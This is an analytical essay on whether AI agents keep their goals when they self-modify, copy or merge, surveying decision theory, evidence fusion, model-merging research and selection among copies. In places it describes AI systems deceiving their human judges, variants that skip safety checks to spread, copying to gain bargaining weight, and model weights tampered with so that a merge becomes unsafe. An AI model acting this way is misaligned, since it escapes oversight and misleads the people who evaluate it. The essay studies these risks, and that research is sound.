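Demski and colleagues say that one decision-maker trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. They consider two versions of an updateless agent, both due to Wei Dai. One chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. A simple proof shows that this agent has no reason to modify itself, because any policy that includes self-modification has the same outward effect as some policy that doesn't. The proof assumes that an agent's rewards depend on what it does, not on how it thinks. But since the whole policy comes from one calculation, no decision-maker has to trust another.

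The other version chooses each action separately, and an agent that does this may not trust its copy. Suppose that an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is its second turn. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it assigns probability q to having pressed green the first time, pressing green is worth 10q dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q). With q at 0.2, green is worth $2 and red $4, so it presses red. It would have modified its earlier self to press green, although both have the same goal.

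For this version, Demski and colleagues prove that under five assumptions the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. A modification can force only one later action and can't trigger further modifications. Forcing that action is worth the same as making the same outward move now and taking the action later anyway. This pair of actions can't be worth more than the best possible pair. The agent knows it will choose its later action by its usual rule, and it expects that choice to fit with its present one and to be at least as good as the later action in the best pair. It therefore gains nothing by forcing the choice now.

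The agent doesn't have to know what it will do, which is consistent with the Vingean principle, but it has to know how good its future choice will be, or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that this requirement almost violates the principle. Because "never strictly prefers" allows indifference, the theorem establishes reflective consistency but not reflective stability. The model doesn't treat time explicitly, so its two decisions could probably be made by two copies just as well as by one agent on two days. The copies would need the same starting probabilities and the same utility function, but the egoist's copies have different utility functions.

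*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the theorem to an agent that makes mistakes and learns from them. It separates the agent's errors about how good its future choice will be, how its choices fit together, and whether it will follow its own rule. Self-modification can look better to the agent than leaving itself unchanged by at most the sum of these errors. If they are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, that limit is 0.06. As the agent learns, the average error over all rounds tends to zero if either some assumptions about how its choices are related hold or the agent commits to keep exploring.

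A low average error doesn't rule out the mistakes that matter most here. Suppose that the error is 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 in all others. After 1,024 rounds the average is about 0.01, and it keeps falling, but the large errors never stop. If the agent accepts an irreversible change in one of those rounds, it may have no later rounds in which to learn. Demski and colleagues similarly point out that an agent can't observe the full consequences of a permanent modification in any finite time.

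### A record instead of a proof

Most real systems don't act on proofs, so one objection is that an AI could judge its copy by its past results, as people judge colleagues. Some systems already choose their successors this way. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and build further on the versions that do best in programming tests. An exact copy is even easier to judge, because it has the same program as its original, so the original's record is evidence about both. If the original only needs to know that the copy reasons no worse than itself, it can compare the two programs line by line. Löb's theorem blocks a proof that the copy's conclusions are true, but it doesn't make them less reliable than the original's.

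I think this answers much of the worry about exact copies. Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They study provers because these seemed the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. In a document from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, MIRI replies to a reviewer that the systems it has in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. The obstacle to proving a copy safe is therefore a poor reason to predict that an AI will refuse to copy itself, though it does show that an agent's confidence in its own reasoning has to come partly from outside that reasoning.

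A record of 10,000 decisions without a failure is still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the copy would very probably fail at least once in its next 10,000 decisions. This estimate also assumes that the new decisions resemble the old ones. A proof can cover every situation its assumptions describe, including ones that have never come up, but it is no help if the assumptions are wrong.

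Tests are even less reliable when the successor isn't an exact copy. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a "gate", a program that always gives a verdict on whether a proposed successor is better than the present agent. It proves that no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. The proof builds a successor that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The same argument also rules out a gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time.

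Limiting the length of the test and the number of candidates makes a reliable search possible, but only for the score on that limited test. Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which this score rises at every step while the true score falls. For example, each new version might do one more task correctly during the test and two fewer afterwards. After ten versions, the test score would be up by 10 and the true score, which counts both periods, down by 10. Wang and colleagues found a milder mismatch in practice, where an agent's score on coding tests was a poor guide to how well it could go on improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts such a limit and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

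Copying can put an agent in a situation that its record doesn't cover. The agent may have built its whole record while it was the only one of its kind, with no other agent using the same electricity or responding to the same library fire. The record may also be misleading because only the survivors remember it, as with AIXI after repeated copy-then-delete.

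## What goal a merged agent has

A merged agent has two predecessors, so it can inherit two sets of memories, two bodies of evidence and two goals. If the predecessors are copies that still have the same goal and beliefs, merging them means keeping one and deleting the other. Two such chess robots lose nothing by this if one machine has time to play all the games. Because the copies run the same program on the same memories, they would agree even if they were wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

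More often, the copies will have worked apart for a while and learned different things. Agents built separately, and copies whose goal contains the word "me", may also have different goals.

### Pooling what two copies have learned

If two copies have the same unselfish goal, the merged agent can keep that goal unchanged, but the copies' memories and promises may conflict. Suppose copy A spent Monday in the workshop and copy B spent it in the warehouse. If the merged agent stores both "I was in the workshop on Monday" and "I was in the warehouse on Monday", the memories contradict each other. Each memory formed after copying therefore needs a label showing which copy formed it, while the merged agent should keep only one version of each earlier memory. The merged agent also takes on both copies' promises, and the copies may have promised the same hour to different people.

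Evidence needs more care. Suppose the agent had odds of 4:1 that a batch of wire was sound when it was copied. A's later tests turn out in a way that is three times as likely if the wire is sound, so A's odds are now 12:1. B's separate tests double its odds to 8:1. The merged agent could combine these odds in several ways:

| Method | Odds that the wire is sound | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | About 9.6:1 | 91% |
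| Multiply the two odds | 96:1 | 99% |
| Multiply them, then divide by the shared 4:1 | 24:1 | 96% |

Only the last answer is right, since 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Averaging makes the merged agent less confident than A, although B's tests support A's conclusion. Multiplying alone counts the evidence from before copying twice. Dagan and Ahmed (2021), in *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion*, use the general form of the correct rule for robots that share observations:

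merged belief ∝ (A's belief × B's belief) / (belief from the evidence they share)

Without the division, an agent could make itself nearly certain of anything it thought likely. If it copied itself and merged back together three times without learning anything, its odds would go from 4:1 to 16:1, then 256:1, then 65,536:1.

*Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) calls this error "data incest" and says that the exact rule requires the agents to track where every piece of information came from. Copies can save their beliefs at the moment of copying, but they also have to track any information they later share, such as a news report they both read or messages they send each other.

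The rule also assumes that the errors in the copies' observations are independent, which is doubtful when the same program makes both. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a language-model agent report repeatedly on the same evidence and combined the reports as if they were independent. The resulting range of estimates contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32. The agent's errors in reading the evidence had a correlation of about 0.72. If errors are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation ρ, then k readings are worth k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent ones, so 32 readings here are worth only about 1.4. Bara also proves that the reports alone can't always show whether they repeat one piece of evidence or confirm each other independently. So a merged agent that has lost track of its sources can't reliably recover them by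 comparing what its predecessors believed.

Discarding every report that might be a repeat can also make answers worse. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave language models six reports from two sources and told them to count each source once. In one condition, reports from the same source had independent errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases in this condition, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they ignored good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in this condition, but it did better when each source's reports were exact repeats.

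### Adding two goals together

Agents with different goals have to agree on what the merged agent will want. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) describes merging as building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of both utility functions, then giving it everything the first two own. He thinks AIs may prefer this to trading, because trading partners have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts, while merging agents only need to check the new AI once, as they build it.

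The main argument for a weighted average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Applied to a merger, it has four conditions:

- Each original agent maximises expected utility.
- The merged agent does too.
- They all assign the same probabilities to outcomes.
- If all the originals prefer one option to another, so does the merged agent, and if they are all indifferent, it is indifferent.

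The merged agent's utility function must then be, apart from a constant,

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where neither weight is negative. To see why, plot each available policy as a point, with the first agent's expected utility on one axis and the second's on the other. Choosing between two policies at random gives any point on the line between them, so the available points form a shape with no dents. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one agent without being worse for the other. Such a policy lies on the outer edge of the shape, where a straight line can touch it without cutting through. The slope of that line gives the weights, and the policy maximises the weighted sum.

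Other rules can lead to choices that both originals dislike. Suppose a merged agent cares only about whichever goal is less satisfied. It must choose between a certain outcome worth 4 to each original and a fair coin toss that gives 10 to one and 0 to the other. The toss always leaves one goal with 0, so the merged agent takes the certain 4, although the toss has an expected value of 5 for each original. An agent that adds the utilities chooses the toss, because its total is 10 rather than 8. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this kind of failure to argue that an AI serving many people should add up their utilities, even if they dislike the idea.

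But two agents may refuse to merge on these terms. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagines one AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and another that wants the same for staples. Suppose a merged agent could achieve the first goal with probability 0.90 or the second with probability 0.89. If it weighted the two goals equally, it would always make paperclips, so the staple maximiser would have no chance of success. If fighting would give each AI a 0.3 chance of success, the staple maximiser would rather fight.

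The two could solve this by tossing a coin to decide which goal the new agent gets. Their success probabilities would then be 0.45 and 0.445, and both would agree. They have to toss the coin before building the agent, because an agent that maximises the sum never values a toss above the better of its two results. The merged agent then has only one of its predecessors' goals, though both approved of building it.

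### When the agents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also requires shared probabilities. Dai gives the example of two AIs that find a safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, and is 90% sure of a different combination. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own combination. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45, expect only 1.35 from either, and try neither, so the two AIs would refuse to merge.

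Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, found what a Pareto-optimal agreement looks like when the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. After observations o, the merged agent chooses the action that maximises

w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[U₁] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[U₂]

P₁(o) is the probability that the first party gave to those observations in advance, allowing for the agent's own actions. E₁ is the expectation under that party's beliefs. The agent therefore evaluates each party's goal using that party's beliefs, and shifts weight towards the party that better predicted the observations. If both parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's.

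In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If they start with equal weights, the robot's options have these values once it sees the cake, with the weights scaled to add up to 1:

| Colour | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
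|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

The robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right about its colour. Before seeing the cake, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which beats the 20 they would get from sharing. No fixed weights can achieve this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake, and outside that range it favours the same person whatever the colour. The agreement is in effect a bet on the colour, although neither of them cares about the colour.

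### Whether the merged goal is stable

From the outside, this robot's goal seems to drift. It starts out caring equally about Alice and Bob, but after one red cake it gives Alice nine times as much weight as Bob. Yet it would lose by fixing the weights at 0.9 and 0.1 to protect its new priorities.

Suppose it will divide a second cake, and Alice and Bob make the same predictions again. If the robot fixes its weights now, it will give Alice the second cake whatever its colour, which it values at 0.9 × 30 = 27. If it lets the weights keep shifting, a red cake still goes to Alice. A green one would leave each of them with one correct prediction and equal weights, so the robot would split it. By the robot's present weights, this plan is worth

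0.9 × 0.9 × 30 + (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 20 = 27.9

So the robot prefers a successor whose weights keep shifting. Its rule for setting priorities stays the same, although the priorities change. We can see why from Critch's proof, which treats the robot as one ordinary agent that doesn't know which of two imaginary worlds it is in. In one world Alice's beliefs are correct and the agent should pursue her goal, and in the other the same is true for Bob. Each cake is evidence about which world the agent is in, and an agent has no reason to stop itself from learning from evidence it expects to use well.

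Bob may feel differently about the agreement after losing. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) note that such agreements depend on the parties remaining willing to uphold them once the bets have been settled. A complete merger makes the agreement easier to uphold, because the original agents no longer exist and the merged agent has no wish to renegotiate. But Critch's model sharply separates the agent from its environment, and he considers it unsuitable for a machine that somebody might copy or simulate. The theorem therefore doesn't cover what happens to the agreement if the merged agent splits again.

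Copies of one agent should rarely need shifting weights. They started with the same beliefs, so if they disagree about the facts, it is usually because they have seen different evidence. Once they pool that evidence, they should agree about the facts, and fixed weights are enough even if their goals differ.

The merging agents may still want to choose the weights before they pool their evidence. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while the parties are uncertain. The egoist's two copies were in this position. Both would have voted for giving, but only before they knew which of them was the chooser.

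### Whether copying buys extra weight

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Even an agreement that gives one party all the weight is Pareto optimal. The weights also depend on the scale of each agent's utility function. Multiplying a function by 10 doesn't change what an agent does by itself, but it gives the agent ten times the influence in a sum with fixed weights. So the agents have to bargain, and the result will depend partly on what each could achieve without a deal. Critch warns that agents may exaggerate how well they could do without one.

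One standard answer is John Nash's bargaining solution, which chooses the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser are dividing a stock of wire, which neither can use without the other's consent. If paperclips get a share x, the product is x(1−x), which is highest when x is 1/2. If the paperclip maximiser first copies itself, and the rules count the copy as a third party, the product becomes x·x·(1−x), which is highest when x is 2/3. With k paperclip maximisers, the share is k/(k+1), so nine of them would get 90% of the wire. The staple maximiser has the same incentive to copy itself. If each side ends up with nine agents, the shares are equal again, and each side has spent resources on eight extra agents.

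Economists call the reverse of this effect the joint-bargaining paradox. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, treat a coalition as a single player and find that forming one doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where everyone has to agree. In the wire example, if two paperclip maximisers merged before negotiating, their share would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

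The staple maximiser has good reason to reject the larger claim. The extra copy brings no wire and wants exactly what its original wanted, so its refusal adds nothing to the original's. Copies deserve more weight in bargaining only if they improve what their side could do without a deal, for example by working or fighting. A simple safeguard is to have copies share their original's weight, so that copying alone gains nothing.

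This safeguard works only if the other parties can tell which agents are copies. The problem resembles a Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many, and Bara's term for a report that adds no evidence, an "epistemic Sybil", comes from the same idea. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) raise the issue for elections in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, arguing that if somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society will have to regulate their creation or change the principle of one person, one vote.

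### Merging neural networks

Engineers already merge language models. These models have no explicit utility functions to add, so engineers combine their network weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These are unrelated to bargaining weights. Engineers can average the weights of two models, or add together the changes that training made to each. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes subtracting such changes to remove behaviour like toxic language.

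Adding changes carries a risk of double counting much like the one with evidence. Suppose two models went through the same safety training before each learned a different task. Measured from the network before safety training, both sets of changes include that training, so adding them counts it twice. To avoid this, engineers can measure the changes from the last version the models had in common:

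merged weights = first model + second model − common ancestor

The rule for evidence has the same form when written with logarithms, since log 12 + log 8 − log 4 = log 24. Adding log odds gives a correct belief, but adding network weights doesn't guarantee that the merged model will behave like a combination of the two models.

In tests, safety behaviour that both models share often survives merging. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) describes ten models made by merging every pair of five Llama 2 models, each trained on a different task. Without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), none of the merged models complied with the harmful requests in a standard test. This test measures refusals in fairly old models, so it is weak evidence of whether a merged agent would keep a long-term goal.

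Merging a safety-trained model with one that lacks safety training can weaken its safe behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 with their base models in varying proportions. Safety scores on a test of toxic language fell towards those of the base models, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. *SafeMERGE* (2025) instead merged only selected layers to restore safety that models had lost while learning new tasks. A version of Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics problems became less harmful than the original model and slightly better at mathematics than before the merge.

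Merging two models that each seem safe can produce an unsafe one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) altered the weights of pairs of models so that the changes did little harm until the models were merged. Merges of unaltered models scored between 1.9% and 24.0% on a measure of harmful behaviour, about the same as their source models or slightly lower. Merges of the altered models scored between 71.9% and 85.4%. A merged model therefore needs its own testing, even if both source models have passed every test.

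## Copying errors, later learning and selection among copies

An agent may approve of every copy it makes and still have distant descendants with different goals. Small errors can build up as copies make further copies, copies can learn different things, and a variant that copies itself more often can crowd out the rest. The argument for goal protection concerns what an agent chooses, so it doesn't rule out these changes, which can happen without any agent wanting them.

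### Errors and majority votes

A computer stores a goal as bits, each either 0 or 1, and can restore a slightly faded bit to whichever value is nearer. Small errors therefore don't build up with repeated copying, as they do in photocopies of photocopies, and a digital copy is exact unless a bit has flipped.

To correct flipped bits, an agent can store three versions of its goal and use, for each bit, the value that at least two of them share. Suppose each version has a probability p of being wrong at a given bit, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two versions are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

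3p²(1−p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, this error rate is about 3 in a million per bit. For a goal 1,000 bits long, roughly 125 letters of text, the chance that every bit is right rises from 37% with one version to 99.7% with three. Five versions reduce the error rate per bit to about 1 in 100 million.

The agent has to keep repeating the vote. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping every year. If the agent votes each year and rewrites all three versions with the result, a given bit has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong after 1,000 years. If it waits 1,000 years before voting, each version has a 43% chance of being wrong at that bit, and the vote only reduces this to 40%.

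These figures also depend on the errors being independent. If a bug in the copying program changes the same bit in every version once in 100,000 times, the vote will fail at least that often, however many versions there are. Voting also doesn't protect the parts of a system that nobody compares. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of a robot arm with a construction error that makes it build other arms with the same error, even though the blueprint hasn't changed. In software, a fault in the program that reads the goal could spread in the same way while the stored goal stayed unchanged.

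### How long error correction could hold a goal fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI would make it possible to keep a set of values in force for millions or even trillions of years. AI systems could store complex values digitally, error correction could keep them exact, and copies in distant places could survive local disasters. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or a good idea.

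In a reply to a reader, one of them estimated the storage needed. He used an error rate reported for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumed a daily vote for a billion years.

| Versions of each bit | Chance that a given bit goes wrong | Effect on a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nothing usable left |
| 3 | About 2 in 10 billion | About 2 million wrong bits |
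| 5 | About 1 in 10²⁰ | 99.99% chance of no wrong bits |

Voting doesn't help if an earthquake destroys the whole machine, so he also assumed five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day and each restored within a day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵, or about 0.04% over a billion years. Five versions at each of five sites take up 25 times the original storage.

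Any fixed number of copies will eventually be lost if there is a constant risk of losing them all. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows that the number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of time to give some chance of surviving forever. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of disappearing in any year, and the survivors replace those that are lost. If there are 1 + 2·log₁₀(t) copies in year t, rounded up, the chance of losing them all that year is at most 0.1/t². Over all future years, these risks add up to about 16%. The agent needs 3 copies in year 10 and 13 in year one million. This again assumes that the copies' risks are independent.

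The storage scheme also needs a civilisation that supplies electricity, replaces worn-out hardware and isn't overthrown. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume a dominant institution that can stop anyone from building a rival of similar strength. This institution could still fail if it met a more powerful alien civilisation, and it would end when the universe ran out of usable resources. They accept that several competing powers could prevent lock-in, but think these powers might instead agree on a lasting compromise or each become stable separately.

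The reader who asked about storage wondered whether a civilisation that used 24 of every 25 units for redundancy would lose out to less careful rivals. The reply was that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need this much protection. Random errors might also split a civilisation into quarrelling factions, so preventing them could make it stronger. Protecting only a few files seems a good answer if the goal takes up a small file, but it is less convincing if the goal can't be separated from everything else the agent has learned.

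### Copies that keep learning

Error correction works on a stored goal because any change to the goal is an error. An agent's memory is supposed to change as the agent learns, so a vote among copies doesn't show which changes are errors.

Suppose two copies of an agent that loves books spend a year in different cities. If their goal is in a file that learning can't alter, they will end the year with different beliefs but the same goal. One may install sprinklers and the other may move its books to a cellar, because they have learned different things about fires. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, one of its authors says that redundancy and error correction alone, if there is enough of both, could preserve a "values-file" like this.

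To keep its goal the same, an agent must preserve both the file that states the goal and whatever determines what the words in it refer to. If one copy has learned to count e-books as books and the other hasn't, the same words now mean different things to them. The agent must also keep its rule for turning the goal into choices, since a satisficer and a maximiser can have the same utility function and act quite differently.

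According to Finnveden and colleagues, people's values appear to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, rather than stored in a separate file. If an AI's values are like this too, new experience could change them, and there would be no separate part to freeze to prevent this.

Two such copies diverge faster when their experiences consistently push their goals in different directions. Suppose an agent's goal gives some weight to working quickly, and each day's experience moves this weight by 0.001, up or down at random. After 10,000 days, each copy's weight will typically have moved about 0.1 from where it started, and the two weights will be about 0.14 apart. But if one copy works in an emergency ward, where speed helps every day, and the other repairs watches, which takes patience, the first copy's weight rises every day while the second's falls. The gap then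 grows by 0.002 a day and reaches 0.14 in 70 days.

Restarting each copy from the saved original every 100 days would keep the random drift to about 0.01. Each copy would also forget everything it had learned in those 100 days, unless it could save the facts without the changes in its values, in which case it would have little need to restart.

Freezing a goal also preserves its mistakes. If the book lover's designers defined "book" before e-books existed, the agent may let a digital library disappear to save a shelf of old telephone directories. It will not treat this as a mistake, because it has succeeded by its frozen definition.

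A commenter on *AGI and Lock-In* raises a harder problem by imagining a civilisation that has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but the civilisation's AIs all share a flaw in reasoning that leads them to accept it, so they adopt the design. The stored goal is intact, but the civilisation now produces something else. It could have locked in one particular design instead, but that design might itself be flawed or far from the best.

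The civilisation could try to ban any reasoning that might change its values. The commenter doubts that anyone could build a filter to recognise such reasoning, partly because new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. He also thinks feasibility is the wrong test, since there would be little point in locking in values by a method that lost 99% of what the future could have been worth.

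One of the paper's authors largely agrees that the outcome is open for a civilisation that wants to keep thinking about its values. He suggests repeating the reasoning under different conditions and having many people and AIs review each argument. This helps for the same reason a majority vote does, and only if the reviewers' errors are independent, so exact copies would make the worst reviewers.

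### A variant that copies itself more

Even a very rare error can matter if it affects copying. Suppose that one agent in a million has a fault that makes it skip a slow safety check before it copies itself. As a result it leaves 10% more copies per generation than the others do, and its copies inherit the fault. The ratio of variants to normal agents starts at about 1 to 1,000,000 and grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. The two groups are equal when

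1.1^t = 1,000,000

t = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 13.82 / 0.0953 ≈ 145

| Generation | Variant's share of all agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 50 | 0.012% |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 145 | 50% |
| 200 | 99.5% |

A random sample of agents from the first 100 generations would probably show nothing wrong. The calculation is the same even if the normal agents disapprove of the variant and the variant has no wish to spread. If the variant also happens to have a different goal, that goal will spread with it.

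A formula due to George Price covers both copying errors and selection. In the form given by Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, it applies to any measurable trait z:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change in z from parent to copy

Here f is an agent's fitness, the rate at which it leaves copies, and f̄ is the average fitness. The covariance measures how far agents with more of the trait also leave more copies. The last term covers copying errors, as well as learning if copies inherit what their parents have learned. It gives more weight to parents with more copies.

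In the example, let z be 1 for a variant and 0 for a normal agent. If all copies are exact, the last term is zero. The covariance term adds 0.00001 percentage points to the variant's share in the first generation, but 2.4 percentage points when the two groups are equal in size. Error correction can reduce the last term almost to zero, but it doesn't stop selection among variants that already exist.

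### Eigen's error threshold

Selection can also preserve a goal, if agents with that goal leave more copies. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying has to be for this to happen. Suppose the most successful version of a program leaves σ times as many copies as any other version, that it is L bits long, and that each bit has a probability u of being copied wrongly. Its exact form survives only if

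σ(1−u)^L > 1

which for small u means roughly

u < ln(σ) / L

The factor (1−u)^L is the chance that a copy has no errors. The left side is therefore the number of exact copies the best version leaves for every copy left by one of the others. If it is below 1, the best version's miscopied descendants eventually replace it, even though it is better at copying itself than any of them. This simple form assumes that all altered versions do equally badly and that no error turns an altered version back into the original.

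For a version 1,000 bits long with a 10% advantage, u has to be below about 1 in 10,500.

| Copying method | Error rate per bit | Exact copies | σ(1−u)^L | Long-run share of the exact version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.40 | 0% |
| Majority vote among three | 3 in a million | 99.7% | 1.10 | 97% |

Majority voting makes new variants rarer, but it also helps preserve a variant that copies itself more often. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, such a variant might lose its advantage through further errors before it could spread, but accurate copying lets its descendants keep that advantage.

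A goal that brings no extra copies has a σ of 1. Since ln(1) is 0, selection cannot preserve it at any error rate above zero, so it lasts only as long as the copying stays exact. With a vote among three versions, half of the lines of descent would have at least one wrong bit after about 230 generations. With five versions, this would take about 69,000 generations.

A version can also succeed because errors do it little harm. Suppose version A leaves 1.5 copies per generation, but only 60% of them are exact and the rest don't work. Version B leaves 1.2 copies, and even the inexact ones work as well as the original. A leaves 0.9 working copies and B leaves 1.2, so B and its slightly altered descendants replace A. Harris calls this "survival of the flattest" and notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. So a loosely worded goal might outlast a more exact one if it still leads to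 much the same behaviour after a small error.

### Whether selection will favour selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection will shape AI much as it shaped living things. AI systems vary, they keep features of earlier systems, and some spread more than others, which is all that natural selection requires. Companies and armies will adopt whichever systems help them beat their rivals. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will usually do better. Even if some developers build AIs that care about people, he expects other developers' less caring AIs to outcompete them. He also expects this to happen fast, since AIs might modify themselves thousands of times an hour. At 1,000 generations an hour, the variant in the example would match the rest in under nine minutes.

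Hendrycks calls a trait "selfish" if it helps AIs spread or gain influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI's goal refers to itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) counts an AI as behaving selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand, because people then have less control. Two paperclip maximisers with the same unselfish goal could differ in how selfish they are in this sense.

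#### What selection needs

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argued that competition between things that copy themselves leads to complex new traits only if some reproduce much more than others, descendants inherit traits accurately for many generations, and much of the population is replaced frequently. A successful company may start another, but much of its character comes from its leaders, whom it can't copy.

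Tiny self-copying machines could inherit their traits accurately, but their designers could keep the traits from varying. Yudkowsky mentions a proposal to encrypt the copying instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles the whole decrypted text. A miscopied machine would then almost certainly not work, which is much safer than working slightly differently.

He also considers a defect that bypasses the instructions and lets a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. If the machines kept doubling, this variant would take about 63,000 years to grow from one in a million machines to half of them. But within two days, a single machine that doubled every 1,000 seconds would have more descendants than there are atoms in the Earth, so the doubling would have to stop long before the variant made up half the machines. After that, selection can continue only if new machines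 keep replacing old ones.

A commenter replied that selection doesn't need to build anything complex to be dangerous. Suppose each machine has a circuit that limits its copying, and an error disables that circuit in one machine. A single step of selection is then enough for that machine's descendants to take over. This objection seems stronger for goals, because losing a restraint usually takes a smaller change than gaining an ability. Designers who rely on error correction therefore have to prevent almost every such error or catch the variant before it spreads.

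#### Who controls the copying

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have produced many gentle, obedient dogs by choosing which dogs have puppies, and people who choose which AIs to copy can likewise select against selfishness. They add that control doesn't guarantee safety, since some breeders want fierce dogs and an army may want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision. But they think intelligent AIs might also plan their own development, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind.

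Even imperfect control over copying can stop a variant with a small advantage. Suppose an inspector compares each new agent with the original program and blocks a share c of the variant's copies. The ratio of the variant to the other agents is then multiplied by 1.1 × (1−c) each generation, so it shrinks if c is more than 1/11. Blocking one copy in ten would be enough to make this variant die out. If it left twice as many copies as the others, the inspector would have to block more than half. The inspection also has to happen outside the agents, because this variant skips its own check.

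In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Szentes (2024) examines whether markets could do this without a central authority. He calls a market equilibrium evolutionarily stable if market forces contain the spread of a few machines with slightly changed code. In the example, customers would have to prefer the normal agents strongly enough to cancel the variant's 10% advantage.

Harris's model suggests that control can also have bad results even when it works as intended. In the model, AIs design their successors, which may be very different from them, and people decide how many computing resources each AI's successors get. Average fitness can fall as well as rise. But Harris also considers what happens if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Harris proves that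 locked copies then eventually make up almost the whole population, and that their fitness approaches the highest fitness any reachable program can have. Their designs, including any goals, would be very stable, but Harris proves only that they are good at getting copied.

Harris then supposes that an AI's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real usefulness and from deceiving the people who judge it. If usefulness can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, the population's fitness approaches 13, with both at their maximum. The proof assumes that the two evolve independently, so that a deceptive AI is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing useful successors.

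Boudry and Friederich doubt that selfish AIs would gradually evolve by hiding their motives from their selectors, because an AI that hides its motives to get selected must already be selfish. In Harris's model, deception can start by accident, because an AI that gives human judges too good an impression of its work gets more successors even if it has no motive to mislead them. Harris suggests allocating resources by automatic tests instead of human judgement. AIs might still find ways to score well without doing useful work, but deceiving people would no longer get them more copies.

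## What language models show about copies and their goals

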